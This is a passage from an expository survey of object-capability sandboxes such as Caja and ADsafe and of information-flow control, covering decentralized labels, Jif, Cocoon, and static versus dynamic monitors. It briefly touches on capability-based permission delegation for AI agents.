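*Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) specified a subset of JavaScript that follows the object-capability rules. Google developed Caja so that websites could safely include other people's programs. A script placed directly in a page normally gets all of the page's authority. If a webmail service left scripts in incoming messages, a script could delete the reader's inbox when the reader opened the message. Most sites therefore removed scripts from outside content, but Caja let a site run a script with only the references the site chose to supply.

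Caja's translator, the "cajoler", rejected some code and inserted checks into the rest. The main restrictions were:

- Caja banned the features `with` and `eval`, and all names ending in two underscores. One such name, `__proto__`, gave programs access to an object's *prototype*, the object from which it inherits behaviour.
- Names ending in one underscore were private, and an object's code could use them only on the object itself.
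- Functions, prototypes and the objects in the default global environment could not change.
- Each module had its own global environment, and the website had to supply any reference to the outside.

Inside a JavaScript function, the keyword `this` usually refers to the object through which the program called the function. Suppose an object keeps a secret in a private field and also stores an outsider's function. If the outsider calls that function through the object, `this` refers to the object, and the function can read the secret. Caja therefore limited how programs could use any function that mentioned `this`.

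Yahoo! wanted to run outside developers' applications on its own pages and could not review thousands of them by hand. According to *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (2008), it chose Caja's approach, which rewrites code, over that of the ADsafe sandbox, which checks each program and accepts or rejects it. Facebook had its own JavaScript subset, FBJS.

Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, broke both ADsafe and FBJS. All Facebook applications on a page shared JavaScript's built-in `toString` function, and FBJS let them add properties to it. This made the function changeable global state, which the capability rules forbid, and one application could use it to leave a message for another. A related flaw allowed an application to escape the sandbox.

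ADsafe let an advertisement create page elements but not `script` elements, which can run arbitrary code. Its library first compared the requested name with "script" and then passed the name to the browser. One attack bypassed this check by supplying an object instead of text as the name. JavaScript converted the object to text at each step, using a function that the advertisement had written. The function returned "div" for the check and "script" for the browser.

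Maffeis and colleagues reported flaws in ADsafe, which its author quickly fixed. They also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Cajita, the part of Caja without `this`, is capability-safe. The proof did not cover the translation of the fuller language into Cajita.

Finding such flaws by reading the code is hard. In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2015) counted about 60 calls to the browser's document functions and 50 runtime assertions in ADsafe's 1,800-line library. They built a type checker that examines the library in about 20 seconds, and it found several more bugs. Their guarantee for the repaired version assumes that the surrounding page has not added anything to JavaScript's built-in prototypes, although they note that real pages often add to them. Caja was larger, and they quote outside reviewers who called it "hard to review" because nothing listed the properties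 its code had to maintain or where it enforced them.

### How Caja failed

Google used Caja in its own products. Securitum, which published the researcher Bentkowski's account of one attack, explains that developers who added windows to Google Docs could choose Caja as the sandbox for their code. SecurityWeek reports that Bentkowski found a way for an attacker to plant a hostile script in a document. Google fixed the flaw after two weeks, but had to fix it again after he got around the fix by writing the first letter of `window`, the name of the browser's global object, as a character code.

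A 2019 flaw in Caja came from how it renamed forbidden page elements. It turned `<title>` into `<caja-v-title>`, for example, so that the browser would ignore the element's special effects. Browsers treat everything inside a `title` element as plain text, but they didn't recognize the new name, so they interpreted the contents as markup that Caja had never filtered. Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, called this "a complete breach" of the sandbox around the page's contents. Applications that gave outside code no access to page elements were unaffected.

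These attacks did not refute the reasoning about references. In Reid's case, the fault was in the code between JavaScript and the browser, which the proof for the Cajita-based subset did not cover. But Caja's users depended on all of that code, and it had to keep up with every change in browsers and JavaScript.

Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021. In its notice, Google said that Caja had not kept up with web security research and that Google's engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Google directed users of Caja's HTML and CSS filters to its Closure tools, but named no replacement for the part that ran other people's scripts.

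### Hardened JavaScript

JavaScript has since adopted some features that Caja had to add by rewriting code. One is `Object.freeze`, which is now part of the standard language. *Google Caja*, a retrospective by a member of the team, credits Miller's advocacy for its adoption. It also traces the later work through *Secure ECMAScript* (ECMAScript is the formal name of the JavaScript standard) to *Hardened JavaScript*, with funding from Agoric, a smart-contract company. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, which would have closed the message channel between Facebook applications.

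Researchers had already studied a restricted JavaScript that the language's standards committee designed for isolation. *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical Javascript APIs* (Taly, 2011) describes a tool that checks whether untrusted code in that language can get around the trusted functions a page gives it. The tool found another hole in ADsafe that earlier scrutiny had missed, and verified the repaired version.

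The *Compartments* proposal would let a JavaScript program create separate global environments and choose what each contains. Caja's modules did this by rewriting code. Compartments are still a proposal, so programs usually get them from a library.

In *Comparing capability systems* (March 2026), Karp asked other capability designers to help him classify current systems. Miller replied that Hardened JavaScript belongs to the same family as E. He also described Endo, which combines Hardened JavaScript with a protocol for sending capabilities between machines. Agoric uses Endo to make every honest computer that checks its transactions perform the same computation, even if some of them crash and restart. Endo's user interface was still in progress.

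Karp needed the classification for a working group writing a specification for delegating permissions to, by and between AI agents. The group had chosen capabilities, but it needs them to work between organisations, which rules out references that exist only inside one program. Karp expected the group to settle on signed certificates. He thought caretakers would always work but worried about their cost, speed and reliability. The designers of caretakers also cannot know in advance which restrictions an agent will need, because the agent works out its plan as it goes. He suggested that an agent might write its own caretakers, but these would be only as trustworthy as the agent.

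### What revocation leaves behind

The membrane code passes text and numbers through unwrapped. Miller's version does the same, with a comment that data provides only "irrevocable knowledge". Wrapping the budget's text would achieve little, because Bob's program has to read the text to use it and can then copy it. After Alice revokes access, Bob cannot read new revisions, but he can still send the old text to a competitor through any connection his program has.

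Alice could prevent this by running Bob's code herself without any outgoing connections, as Cassie did with Max's calculator. If Bob's program is already running, she can refuse to deal with it, but she cannot remove references it got from someone else.

Alice also cannot cut every connection if Bob's job includes sending price requests to suppliers. She can give his program a facet that reaches only approved suppliers and checks the format of each request. But, as with the mail assistant, the facet cannot identify which parts of a message came from the budget.

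## How can parties who distrust each other label shared data?

Labels could protect Alice's budget where a facet cannot, but someone has to choose them and decide when to remove them. In a military system, a central administrator does this. Companies and individuals who share data often have no one they all trust to do it.

*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives the example of Bob, who wants to prepare his tax return with a program called WebTax. WebTax comes from a firm called Preparer and works out the return using Preparer's private database, which might contain secret methods for reducing tax. Bob keeps his figures in a spreadsheet program that he trusts, but he doesn't trust WebTax to keep them private. Preparer doesn't want its database to leak, whether through malice or through a bug in WebTax.

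With ordinary access control, Bob would have to inspect WebTax's code himself. A classical lattice would help somewhat, since an administrator could create one category for Bob's figures and another for the database. But the finished return would belong to both categories, so neither Bob nor Preparer would have clearance to read it. A trusted subject would have to lower the label, and in the classical model that subject acts with the authority of someone everybody trusts, whereas Bob and Preparer have no such person.

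### Labels with owners

Myers and Liskov solve this by recording in the label who imposed each restriction. In their *decentralized label model*, a label is a set of policies, each with an owner and a list of permitted readers. Bob labels his figures {Bob: Bob}, which means that Bob owns the policy and lets only himself read the data. Semicolons separate the policies in a longer label. The empty label, {}, marks public data.

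A principal can read the data only if every owner permits it. The principals who meet this condition form the label's *effective reader set*, a term from the first account of the model, by Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. For {Alice: Bob, Carol; Dave: Carol, Erin}, the set contains only Carol. It can also be empty. Askarov (2006), in *Introduction to Jif*, gives the example {Alice: Bob; Bob: Carol; Carol: Alice}, which nobody can read. (Some versions of the model treat an owner as a reader of its own policy even if the list omits it. The examples here come out the same either way.)

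When a program combines two values, the result keeps the policies of both, so the join of two labels is the union of their policies:

{Bob: Bob} ⊔ {Preparer: Preparer} = {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

| Data | Label | Effective readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's figures | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |
| Preparer's database | {Preparer: Preparer} | Preparer |
| WebTax's working data and the unreleased return | {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} | Nobody |
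| The return after Preparer releases it | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |

WebTax can compute with data that nobody may read, because the model lets any program process labelled data and restricts only where the program may store or send the results. Output channels have labels too. An untrusted network connection has the label {}, so WebTax cannot send Bob's figures over it.

### Acts-for and the relabeling rule

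Some principals stand for groups or roles. If one principal *acts for* another, it has all of the other's powers. Each member of a group acts for the group, and a manager might act for each member. The relation is transitive, and every principal acts for itself. To let Amy act for Bob, a program needs Bob's authority but not Amy's, because the change only adds to Amy's powers. The parties can therefore manage these relationships without an administrator. The relation is crude because it passes on all of a principal's powers or none, but Myers and Liskov note that a system could separate the power to read from the power to declassify.

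When a program copies a value into a variable, the copy takes on the variable's label. This is safe if the new label is at least as restrictive as the old one. For a policy *I*, let o(*I*) be its owner and R(*I*) its listed readers together with everyone who can act for them. A policy *J* is at least as strict as *I*, written *I* ⊑ *J*, if both of these hold:

- o(*J*) acts for o(*I*)
- R(*J*) ⊆ R(*I*)

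For whole labels, *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ if, for every policy in *L*₁, *L*₂ contains a single policy that is at least as strict. A new owner must be at least as powerful as the old one because an owner can relax its policy later.

By this rule, {Bob: Bob} ⊑ {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, and WebTax may copy Bob's figures into its working data. It may not copy the working data into a variable labelled {Bob: Bob}, because that label has nothing as strict as Preparer's policy. (It would if Bob could act for Preparer.)

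The new label must contain a single policy that is strict enough on its own, because a combination of policies can become less strict later. Suppose the old label is {Bob: Amy} and the new one is {Bob: Amy, Carl; Bob: Amy, Dave}. If nobody acts for anyone else, only Amy can read the data under either label. But if Carl and Dave later both let Erin act for them, Erin could read it under the new label and not under the old one. The rule forbids this change, so a check made before the program runs stays valid when people add relationships. Myers and Liskov proved, using a simple formal account of what labels mean, that the rule allows every safe relabeling and no unsafe one.

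### Who may release data

An owner may relax or remove its own policies but nobody else's. Principals can grant their authority to a program, which can then declassify data on their behalf. Let *L*ₐ be a label with an empty reader list for each principal whose authority the program has. The program may declassify data from *L*₁ to *L*₂ if

*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*ₐ.

The policies in *L*ₐ have empty reader lists, so they are strict enough to match any policy those principals own. Every other policy in *L*₁ still needs a match in *L*₂.

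Preparer grants its authority to WebTax, so *L*ₐ is {Preparer: }. To give Bob his return, WebTax relabels it from {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} to {Bob: Bob}, and the test succeeds. Changing the label to {} would fail the test. Preparer doesn't act for Bob, so nothing on the right-hand side would match Bob's policy. WebTax therefore can't publish the return or even show it to Preparer.

This depends on keeping a separate reader list for each owner. Suppose the label recorded only that Bob and Preparer were the owners and that they had no readers in common. If Preparer then withdrew its restriction, the system couldn't tell which readers Bob had allowed.

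The return inevitably reveals something about the database, and Bob could learn more by submitting many sets of figures and comparing the results. Myers and Liskov suggest that Preparer charge more for each return than the information in it is worth. Preparer can also give its authority only to the small routine that releases the return, so a bug elsewhere in WebTax cannot release the database.

Bob still has to trust his spreadsheet, which has his authority and could release his figures. Both parties also have to trust the computer that enforces the labels. If WebTax ran on a machine Bob fully controlled, he could copy the database.

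The 1997 paper by Myers and Liskov has a longer example, a medical study with four declassifications. A patient's record starts with a policy that lets the patient and the hospital read it. A trusted extractor, acting for the patient, removes identifying details and replaces the patient's policy with one that the researchers own. The researchers then let a statistics package read the data. Its suppliers have a private database, so they must release the package's results before the researchers can read them. Finally, the researchers publish the results. After the first step, the patient owns no policy on the data and relies on the extractor having removed enough. The labels identify who made that decision but can't be used to check whether enough was removed.

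Integrity labels have the same structure but list writers instead of readers. The owner of an integrity policy guarantees that only the listed writers have affected the value. Code also needs an integrity label, because a routine that is supposed to add two numbers could return anything.

### Labels in Java's types

Myers (1999), in *JFlow*, added these labels to Java. He and his colleagues later renamed the language Jif, for Java Information Flow. Each variable has an ordinary type, such as `int`, and a label, and the compiler checks both. Part of WebTax might look like this:

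```java
int{Bob: Bob} income = 50000;
int{Preparer: Preparer} rate = 2;
int{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} result;
int{Bob: Bob} taxReturn;

result = income * rate;   // accepted
taxReturn = result;       // rejected
```

The compiler accepts the first assignment because the label of `result` is the join of the other two. It rejects the second because the label of `taxReturn` lacks Preparer's policy. To release the result, the programmer must write `taxReturn = declassify(result, {Bob: Bob});` in code that has Preparer's authority. A class must declare any authority it uses, and installing one that uses Preparer's authority requires Preparer's permission.

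The compiler also stops implicit flows. After checking the labels, it removes most of them and produces ordinary Java, so the checks add little to the program's running time.

Programmers can leave out many labels. If the declaration of `result` had none, the compiler would infer one from how the program uses the variable, and would still find that no label makes the last line legal. Library code can use *label polymorphism*, which lets one method work with data under any label. A method that adds `x` and `y` returns a value with the label {x; y}, the join of the arguments' labels. Otherwise, programmers would need a separate version for each pair of labels. Classes can also take labels as parameters, so one list class can hold either secret or public items.

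Some labels depend on data that the compiler doesn't have. A bank might keep its accounts in one array, with a different label for each customer. Jif lets a program store labels as values and test them at run time with the `switch label` statement. A label may depend on a secret, and the result of the test can then reveal information about that secret. The compiler therefore restricts what the program can do after the test, as it does after any other branch.

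Myers's example password checker adds only three annotations to ordinary Java. One labels the stored passwords as secret, and another declares the authority of `root`, the principal that owns them. The third declassifies the checker's answer, on the grounds that each wrong guess reveals very little.

JFlow leaves out some of Java's features, such as static variables, because the order in which a program initialises them can carry information. Existing Java libraries have no labels, so programmers have to write labelled wrappers for them. JFlow also lacked a proof of noninterference. In 2000 Myers and Liskov wrote that one seemed feasible soon, but in 2007 Myers and two colleagues reported that nobody had yet produced one for a language as expressive as Jif.

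### Web applications, voting and shared storage

*SIF* (Chong, Vikram and Myers, 2007) describes a framework for building web applications in Jif. It assumes that users may be hostile and that programmers are honest but make mistakes. Earlier versions of Jif fixed the set of principals at compile time, which doesn't suit a website where people open accounts all the time. Jif 3.0 let applications create principals as they ran.

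A web application can lose track of a label when it sends the labeled data to a browser and the browser sends the data back. SIF therefore requires every input field on a page to have a label at least as restrictive as that of any value the application puts there. When the user submits the form, SIF restores the field's label. If a page shows a link only when some secret is true, a click on it reveals the secret to the server, so SIF also requires the code that handles the click to treat that information as secret.

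Chong and colleagues built two applications, a shared calendar and a mail system in which some messages need approval before delivery. The mail system expresses the approval rule as a label. With two reviewers, a new message has the label

{Sender: Recipient, Reviewer1, Reviewer2; Reviewer1: Reviewer1, Reviewer2; Reviewer2: Reviewer1, Reviewer2}.

At first, only the two reviewers can read the message. When a reviewer approves it, the program uses that reviewer's authority to remove their policy. Once both have approved, only the sender's policy is left, and the recipient can read the message.

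The applications needed far more annotation than the password checker:

| Code | Lines | Lines with labels | Declassify and endorse annotations | Separate downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail system | 1,325 | 277 | 76 | 14 |
| Calendar | 1,779 | 443 | 73 | 17 |
| Shared user-management code | 925 | 283 | 31 | 8 |

About a quarter of the lines had labels. The last column counts each deliberate change to a label once, even if it took several annotations, as when a program declassifies every field of a record. Of these 39 downgrades, 12 were part of what the applications were meant to do, such as showing an event to a newly invited guest. Only one was needed because the compiler's analysis was too imprecise. The other 26 were needed because Chong and colleagues chose to label the stored data so that only code with the application's own authority could use it, and that code had to declassify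 whatever it took out.

Programming with labels also exposed flows that are easy to overlook. In the code `x = o.m(); y = 42;`, if `o` is null, the first statement fails and the second never runs, so the value of `y` reveals something about `o`. Chong and colleagues sometimes had to change a method's labels several times as they discovered flows they hadn't planned for. The SIF calendar handled at most 1,503 requests a second, compared with 2,010 for a similar Java program without the protection. The largest slowdown the team measured was 29%.

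Researchers also wrote other substantial programs in Jif besides SIF. Another group had already written an email client, JPmail, in an earlier version of the language. Clarkson, Chong and Myers used Jif for Civitas (2008), a remote voting system designed so that voters can verify the count but can't prove to a coercer how they voted. It divides the work of running an election among several authorities, so voters don't have to trust any single one to keep their votes secret.

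Fabric, which Myers's group at Cornell presented in 2009, doesn't assume that everyone trusts the same computer. It extends Jif to a network of machines run by different parties and treats each machine as a principal. The labels on a piece of data determine which machines may store it or compute with it. In the tax example, Bob and Preparer could trust different machines, but the working data would still need a machine that both trusted.

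### Cocoon: labels as a library

Jif programmers have to give up the standard Java compiler. Lamba, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoon* that special languages and compilers are a major reason few people use this kind of flow control. Cocoon is a library for Rust, a widely used language, and works with Rust's ordinary compiler, although it relies on some features that stable Rust does not yet include.

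One example counts the days on which Alice and Bob are both free without revealing anything else about their calendars. The programmer wraps each calendar entry in a type called `Secret`, which includes a label. The program can open these values only inside a marked *secret block*, which has its own label and may not read up or write down. For the calendars, the block has both Alice's and Bob's labels, and so does the count it returns. The program then declassifies the count and prints it.

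Rust's type checker can compare the labels, but it has no built-in way to stop a function from writing to a file, so the Cocoon library restricts which functions a secret block may call. Programmers mark their own functions as free of such side effects, and Cocoon checks them.

Lamba and colleagues added Cocoon to a Spotify client and to Servo, Mozilla's browser engine, and detected no effect on running time. Compilation can take longer if much of a program handles secrets, but the added time was negligible or zero in these two cases. However, each case study protected only one secret value. They show that a programmer can add labels to a small part of an existing program, but give little evidence of how much work it takes to label most of one, as was done in the SIF applications.

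Cocoon also does less than Jif. It has no integrity labels, and programmers must fix all secrecy labels before the program runs, so a website could not give each new user their own label. Its labels are sets of tags without separate lists of readers. In the calendar example, Cocoon doesn't check whether the call that declassifies the count has Alice's or Bob's authority. Lamba and colleagues count every such call as trusted code, so Alice and Bob depend on someone to audit it.

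## Should flows be checked before a program runs or while it runs?

Jif and Cocoon both catch leaks at compile time, before anyone runs the program. A *monitor* instead follows the program as it runs and steps in when it is about to leak. Monitoring sounds more accurate, because it deals only with what the program actually does. However, it has trouble with a one-line program in which *h* is a secret bit and *l* is public:

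`if h then l := 1 else l := 0`

Afterwards *l* equals *h*, although no statement copied *h*. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) calls this an *implicit flow*. In an *explicit flow*, the program copies or computes one value directly from another. The paper's example of an implicit flow is `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`, where *x* is 0 or 1. If *x* is 1, the program skips the second assignment and *y* still ends up equal to *x*, so a statement that never runs can help reveal a secret.

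Implicit flows can leak much more than one bit. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, describes a function that reports whether a secret number is greater than the caller's guess. A caller who halves the remaining range with each guess can find a 32-bit number in 32 calls.

### Checking both branches in advance

Denning and Denning put their check in the compiler. The programmer declares a fixed security class for every variable. The compiler accepts an assignment only if the join of the classes on the right may flow into the class of the variable on the left. It accepts a conditional or a loop only if the class of the condition may flow into the class of every variable that the code inside might assign, whichever branch runs.

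One example program reads a hundred pairs of values, each a public flag and a secret number. Whenever the flag is set, the program adds one to a counter and the number to a running total. The compiler accepts a public counter because the flags are public, but it requires the total to be secret. If the flags were secret, the counter would have to be secret too, because it would reveal how many of them were set.

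Later researchers usually state this check with a *program-counter label*, written *pc*, which records what someone could learn from knowing that the program had reached the current statement. With λ for the label of a variable or expression, the two main rules are:

- **Assignment.** `x := e` is legal if λ(*e*) ⊔ *pc* ⊑ λ(*x*).
- **Conditional.** `if e then c₁ else c₂` is legal if both *c*₁ and *c*₂ are legal with *pc* raised to *pc* ⊔ λ(*e*). After the conditional, *pc* returns to its earlier value.

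For the one-line program, *pc* starts as public. The condition is secret, so the compiler checks both branches with a secret *pc*. The constant 1 is public, but its join with *pc* is secret, and a secret value may not flow into *l*, so the compiler rejects the program. The compiler would accept the program if *l* were secret too, or if *h* were public.

Denning and Denning justified their rules in terms of the flows that a program's text specifies. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) rewrote the rules as a type system and proved that they guarantee noninterference. A command has the type τ *cmd* if every variable it assigns has class τ or higher. A conditional has this type if its condition has class τ or lower and both branches have the type τ *cmd*. In the one-line program the condition is secret, so both branches would need the type *secret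 cmd*. But `l := 1` assigns a public variable and has only the type *public cmd*. The type system lets the compiler lower a command's type but not raise it, so the program has no valid type.

Volpano and colleagues proved that changing the starting values of the secret variables in a well-typed program does not change the final values of its public variables, provided that the program terminates. Their proof also showed that one apparent leak is harmless. A secret branch may give a starting value to a public variable that exists only inside that branch, because the rules stop the branch from copying that variable to any public variable.

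These rules reject some safe programs. For example, `if h then l := 1 else l := 1` reveals nothing about `h`, but the compiler doesn't compare the two values, so it rejects the program. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can accept exactly the secure programs, since it would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation halts. They therefore chose to reject every program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if that part of the program can never run.

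The rules must also cover everything a branch can change, including a program's permissions. Banerjee and Naumann's *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow* studies a system in which a program permanently loses some permissions when it calls less trusted code. If the program makes such a call only when a secret is true, it can later recover the secret by testing whether it still has those permissions. To prevent this, they treat the set of current permissions as a public variable, which a branch that depends on a secret may not change.

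### Why a monitor misses the other branch

Type checking in advance suits languages such as Java, where every variable has a declared type. JavaScript variables have no declared types, and a web page can create new code while it runs. Researchers who wanted flow control in browsers therefore turned to run-time monitors.

A simple monitor attaches a label to each value. When the program assigns a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, the monitor labels the new value secret. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, show how this fails with a function whose argument `x` is secret:

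```js
function f(x) {
  let y = true;
  let z = true;
  if (x) y = false;
  if (y) z = false;
  return z;
}
```

If `x` is true, the first conditional sets `y` to false and the monitor labels `y` secret. The program then skips the second assignment, so `z` remains true and public. If `x` is false, the program skips the first assignment, so `y` remains true and public. The second conditional then depends on a public value, so the monitor lets the program set `z` to false and keep it public. In both runs, the function returns a copy of `x` with a public label.

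The variable `y` depends on `x` in both runs but has a secret label in only one. Austin and Flanagan call such a value *partially leaked*, and the second conditional completes the leak.

The earlier paper *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) handles implicit flows with a run-time check called *no-sensitive-upgrade*. The monitor halts the program if it tries to assign a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. This prevents any value from becoming partially leaked, but it also halts harmless programs, such as one that sets a public variable in such a branch and never uses it again.

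*Permissive upgrade* lets that harmless program finish. The monitor gives the variable a third label, P, which means the value depends on a secret but might have a public label in another run. The program can keep the value but can't branch on it.

| Statement | `x` false, all three rules | `x` true, simple monitor | `x` true, no-sensitive-upgrade | `x` true, permissive upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
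| `if (x) y = false` | `y` stays true, public | `y` becomes false, secret | Program halts | `y` becomes false, labelled P |
| `if (y) z = false` | `z` becomes false, public | `z` stays true, public | | Program halts |
| `return z` | false, public | true, public | | |

A programmer can prevent the second halt by adding an annotation that makes `y` secret just before the program branches on it. The annotation works because it applies in every run, including those where `y` would otherwise have stayed public. Austin and Flanagan suggest placing these annotations automatically. A website could first release its program with a monitor that inserts an annotation wherever the program would have halted. This trial version gives no security guarantee. Once new annotations become rare, the site could turn on the strict rule. If a later run still halted, the site could add the missing annotation.

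### What a sound monitor must reject

Compilers can also let a variable's label change over the course of a program. The program `secret := 0; if secret then public := 1` is safe because it overwrites the secret before it branches. A *flow-insensitive* analysis rejects it, because it gives each variable one label for the whole program. A *flow-sensitive* analysis updates the label at each assignment, so it treats `secret` as public after the first statement and accepts the program. It also accepts the branch that copies *h* into *l*, but it labels *l* secret from then on and rejects any later statement that sends *l* to a public output.

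With fixed labels, run-time monitors can guarantee the same form of noninterference as compilers and accept more runs. For example, if *h* is secret and the output is public, a compiler rejects `if l then output h else output 1`, while a monitor can accept the runs in which *l* is false.

With changing labels, this advantage disappears. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), proved that no monitor can have all of these properties:

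- It does not look ahead at statements that the program has yet to reach.
- It does not look at the branch that the program skips.
- It is *sound*, so the public outputs it allows do not depend on secrets, leaving aside whether the program keeps running.
- It runs every program that a standard flow-sensitive compiler check accepts, without changing its behaviour.

A monitor with the first two properties is *purely dynamic*. The proof uses three short programs, in which *b* and *l* start as public zeros:

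```
A:  if h = 1 then b := 1;  if b ≠ 1 then l := 1;  output l
B:  if h = 1 then b := 1;  if b ≠ 1 then skip;    output l
C:  if h = 1 then skip;    if b ≠ 1 then l := 1;  output l
```

Program A leaks *h*. B and C are safe and the compiler accepts both, so a monitor with the fourth property must run them unchanged. When *h* is 1, A differs from B only in the branch it skips. A purely dynamic monitor can't detect that difference, so it must let A print 0, as B does. When *h* is 0, A differs from C only in the branch it skips, so the monitor must let A print 1, as C does. A's public output therefore reveals *h*, which makes the monitor unsound.

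A sound, purely dynamic monitor must therefore stop or alter some runs of programs that the compiler would accept. Russo and Sabelfeld give an example program that sets a public variable to 1 or −1 depending on a secret, then branches on that variable. The compiler accepts the program by relabelling the variable as secret. No-sensitive-upgrade halts it at the first assignment, and permissive upgrade halts it at the second conditional.

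The problem is easy to miss. While working on the theorem, Russo and Sabelfeld found that a 1995 method for tracking trust in data was unsound for this reason.

A *hybrid* monitor avoids the limit by analyzing some code that doesn't run, as a compiler would. When the program branches on a secret, the monitor finds the variables that the skipped branch could have assigned and labels them secret too. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that such monitors are sound and accept every program that the flow-sensitive compiler check accepts. They also accept some programs that the compiler check rejects, such as a loop that prints a variable several times and then stores a secret in it just before finishing. The compiler rejects this loop because it has to treat the variable as secret on every pass.

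Hybrid monitors need the code of the skipped branch, and in a browser they have to analyse it as it arrives. Russo and Sabelfeld warn that this can add more overhead than light monitoring. They also leave open how often the two approaches would treat real programs differently, so the theorem doesn't show which one works better in practice.

A monitor's response to a leak can itself reveal a secret. If `output 1` runs only when a secret is true, a monitor that replaces the 1 with a harmless default before printing still reveals that the program took that branch. Suppressing the output altogether avoids this.

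### Running several versions of the program

*Secure multi-execution* runs one copy of the program for each security level instead of tracking flows inside it. The public copy receives dummy values in place of the secrets, and only this copy may write to public outputs. The secret copy receives the real values and writes to secret outputs. Because the public copy never receives the secrets, it can't reveal them, whatever code it runs. For example, if the dummy value for *h* is 0, the public copy of the one-line program always sets *l* to 0.

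The overhead grows with the number of levels. The lattice with two levels and two categories has eight labels, so a program that used them all would need eight copies. A leaking program also keeps running but produces different output, which can confuse its users. For example, if a payroll program publishes the average salary, the public copy calculates it from dummy salaries. Publishing the real average would need a separate mechanism for passing it from the secret copy to the public one.

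*Faceted values* give a similar result in one run. Each sensitive value holds two versions, one for observers who may see the secret (insiders) and one for everyone else (outsiders). Suppose the secret argument `x` to `f` is true and its public version is false. The first conditional then leaves `y` false for insiders and true for outsiders. The second leaves `z` true for insiders and false for outsiders, so outsiders receive false whatever the real value of `x`.

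The program does double work only where the two versions of a value differ, which can save a lot of computation compared with running complete copies. But when it branches on a value whose versions differ, it has to run both branches and keep their effects apart. The number of versions can double with each independent secret. The language's interpreter also has to support faceted values, and publishing a real result is as awkward as with separate copies.

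LIO, a Haskell library, takes a *coarse-grained* approach. It keeps one current label for the whole computation, much like the label on a process in Denning's lattice model. Reading a secret raises this label, and the computation can then write only to places at least as secret. The one-line program must read *h* before it can branch, so its label becomes secret whether *h* is 0 or 1, and LIO refuses the write to *l* in either branch.

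This makes implicit flows easy to handle, but it also makes the checks less precise. After the payroll program reads one salary, it can't write even an unrelated progress message to a public log. Programmers can reduce this problem by doing the secret work in a separate computation, which returns its result in a labelled container. The main computation keeps its lower label as long as it doesn't open the container. Programmers have to organise the program around its secrets from the start and choose the container's label in advance, because a label chosen after reading the secret could reveal something about it.

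### How many warnings are real?

In 2008, King and colleagues tested the compile-time rules on ordinary code. They used JLift, an extension of Jif that analyses whole Java programs without requiring labels on every method. They ran it on three login methods from an SSH library and three cryptographic routines, marking passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public. They then checked the warnings by hand.

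| Cause of the warning | Warnings | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flows through unchecked exceptions | 757 | 51 | 706 |
| Other implicit flows | 113 | 94 | 19 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

Implicit flows produced 870 of the 887 warnings, and 83% of those 870 were false. In Java, almost any statement can raise an *unchecked exception*, which is an error, such as using a missing object, that the code does not have to declare. If such an error stops a program inside a secret branch, an observer can learn that the program took the branch. JLift must therefore warn about the error unless it can prove that it will not happen. For example, it warned that a login routine might create an array of negative length. King and colleagues traced that length to the length of another array, which is never negative.

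The count of false alarms may be somewhat high, because King and colleagues treated a warning as false unless they could confirm that the program could take the path in question. Jif's simple analysis of exceptions also contributed to the count, and a better tool could improve on it. Without unchecked exceptions, only 19 of the remaining 113 implicit-flow warnings were false. But King and colleagues deliberately chose code in which real implicit flows were likely, so most programs would probably have a smaller share of real leaks.

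Ignoring implicit flows, as most taint trackers do, would have removed every false alarm in the study but missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. King and colleagues instead suggest showing explicit flows first and exception warnings last, and letting programmers mark code they have checked in some other way.

### What a program reveals by stopping

Most of these methods guarantee only *termination-insensitive noninterference*, which ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program keeps running. Take this program, where *h* is again a secret bit:

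`while h = 1 do skip; output 1`

The loop assigns nothing, so the typing rules accept it. But the program prints 1 if *h* is 0 and otherwise runs forever. No-sensitive-upgrade has a similar leak, because it halts `f` only when `x` is true. In Cocoon, Lamba and colleagues likewise aim for a guarantee that does not cover leaks through termination, and they also leave out leaks through timing.

A program that produces output as it goes can leak more than one bit:

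```
i := 0
while true do
  output i
  if i = secret then (while true do skip)
  i := i + 1
```

The last number printed is the secret. Some older definitions compare only runs that finish, so they allow a program to print all its secrets and then loop forever. Russo and Sabelfeld's stricter definition requires two runs that differ only in their secrets to produce the same public outputs until one run stops producing any. This rules out printing the secrets directly, but it still allows the counting program.

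Russo and Sabelfeld cite a proof by Askarov and colleagues that an attacker cannot use this kind of leak to learn a whole secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. The counting program would need up to 2¹²⁸ outputs to reveal a 128-bit key, but at most 10,000 to reveal a four-digit PIN.

The limit applies to a single run. If an attacker supplies the program and can restart it, each run can test a different bit of the key and loop forever if that bit is 1. An observer who waits long enough to tell the two cases apart can then learn the 128-bit key in 128 runs.

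## Can an operating system enforce flow rules on programs it does not understand?

An operating system can enforce flow rules on a program without having its source code or controlling how it runs, whereas a compiler or monitor that follows values through the program's variables needs one or the other. The operating system applies Denning's rule for processes, which holds regardless of what code a process runs. Its kernel labels each process, file and network connection, and checks each message between them. People can therefore run existing programs written in any language under a label, even if the programs are hostile.

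Researchers at MIT, Stanford and UCLA built three such systems: Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007). All three let ordinary processes create labels and authorise the release of labelled data, much as Myers and Liskov's decentralized labels do inside a Java program. Flume has the simplest rules of the three.

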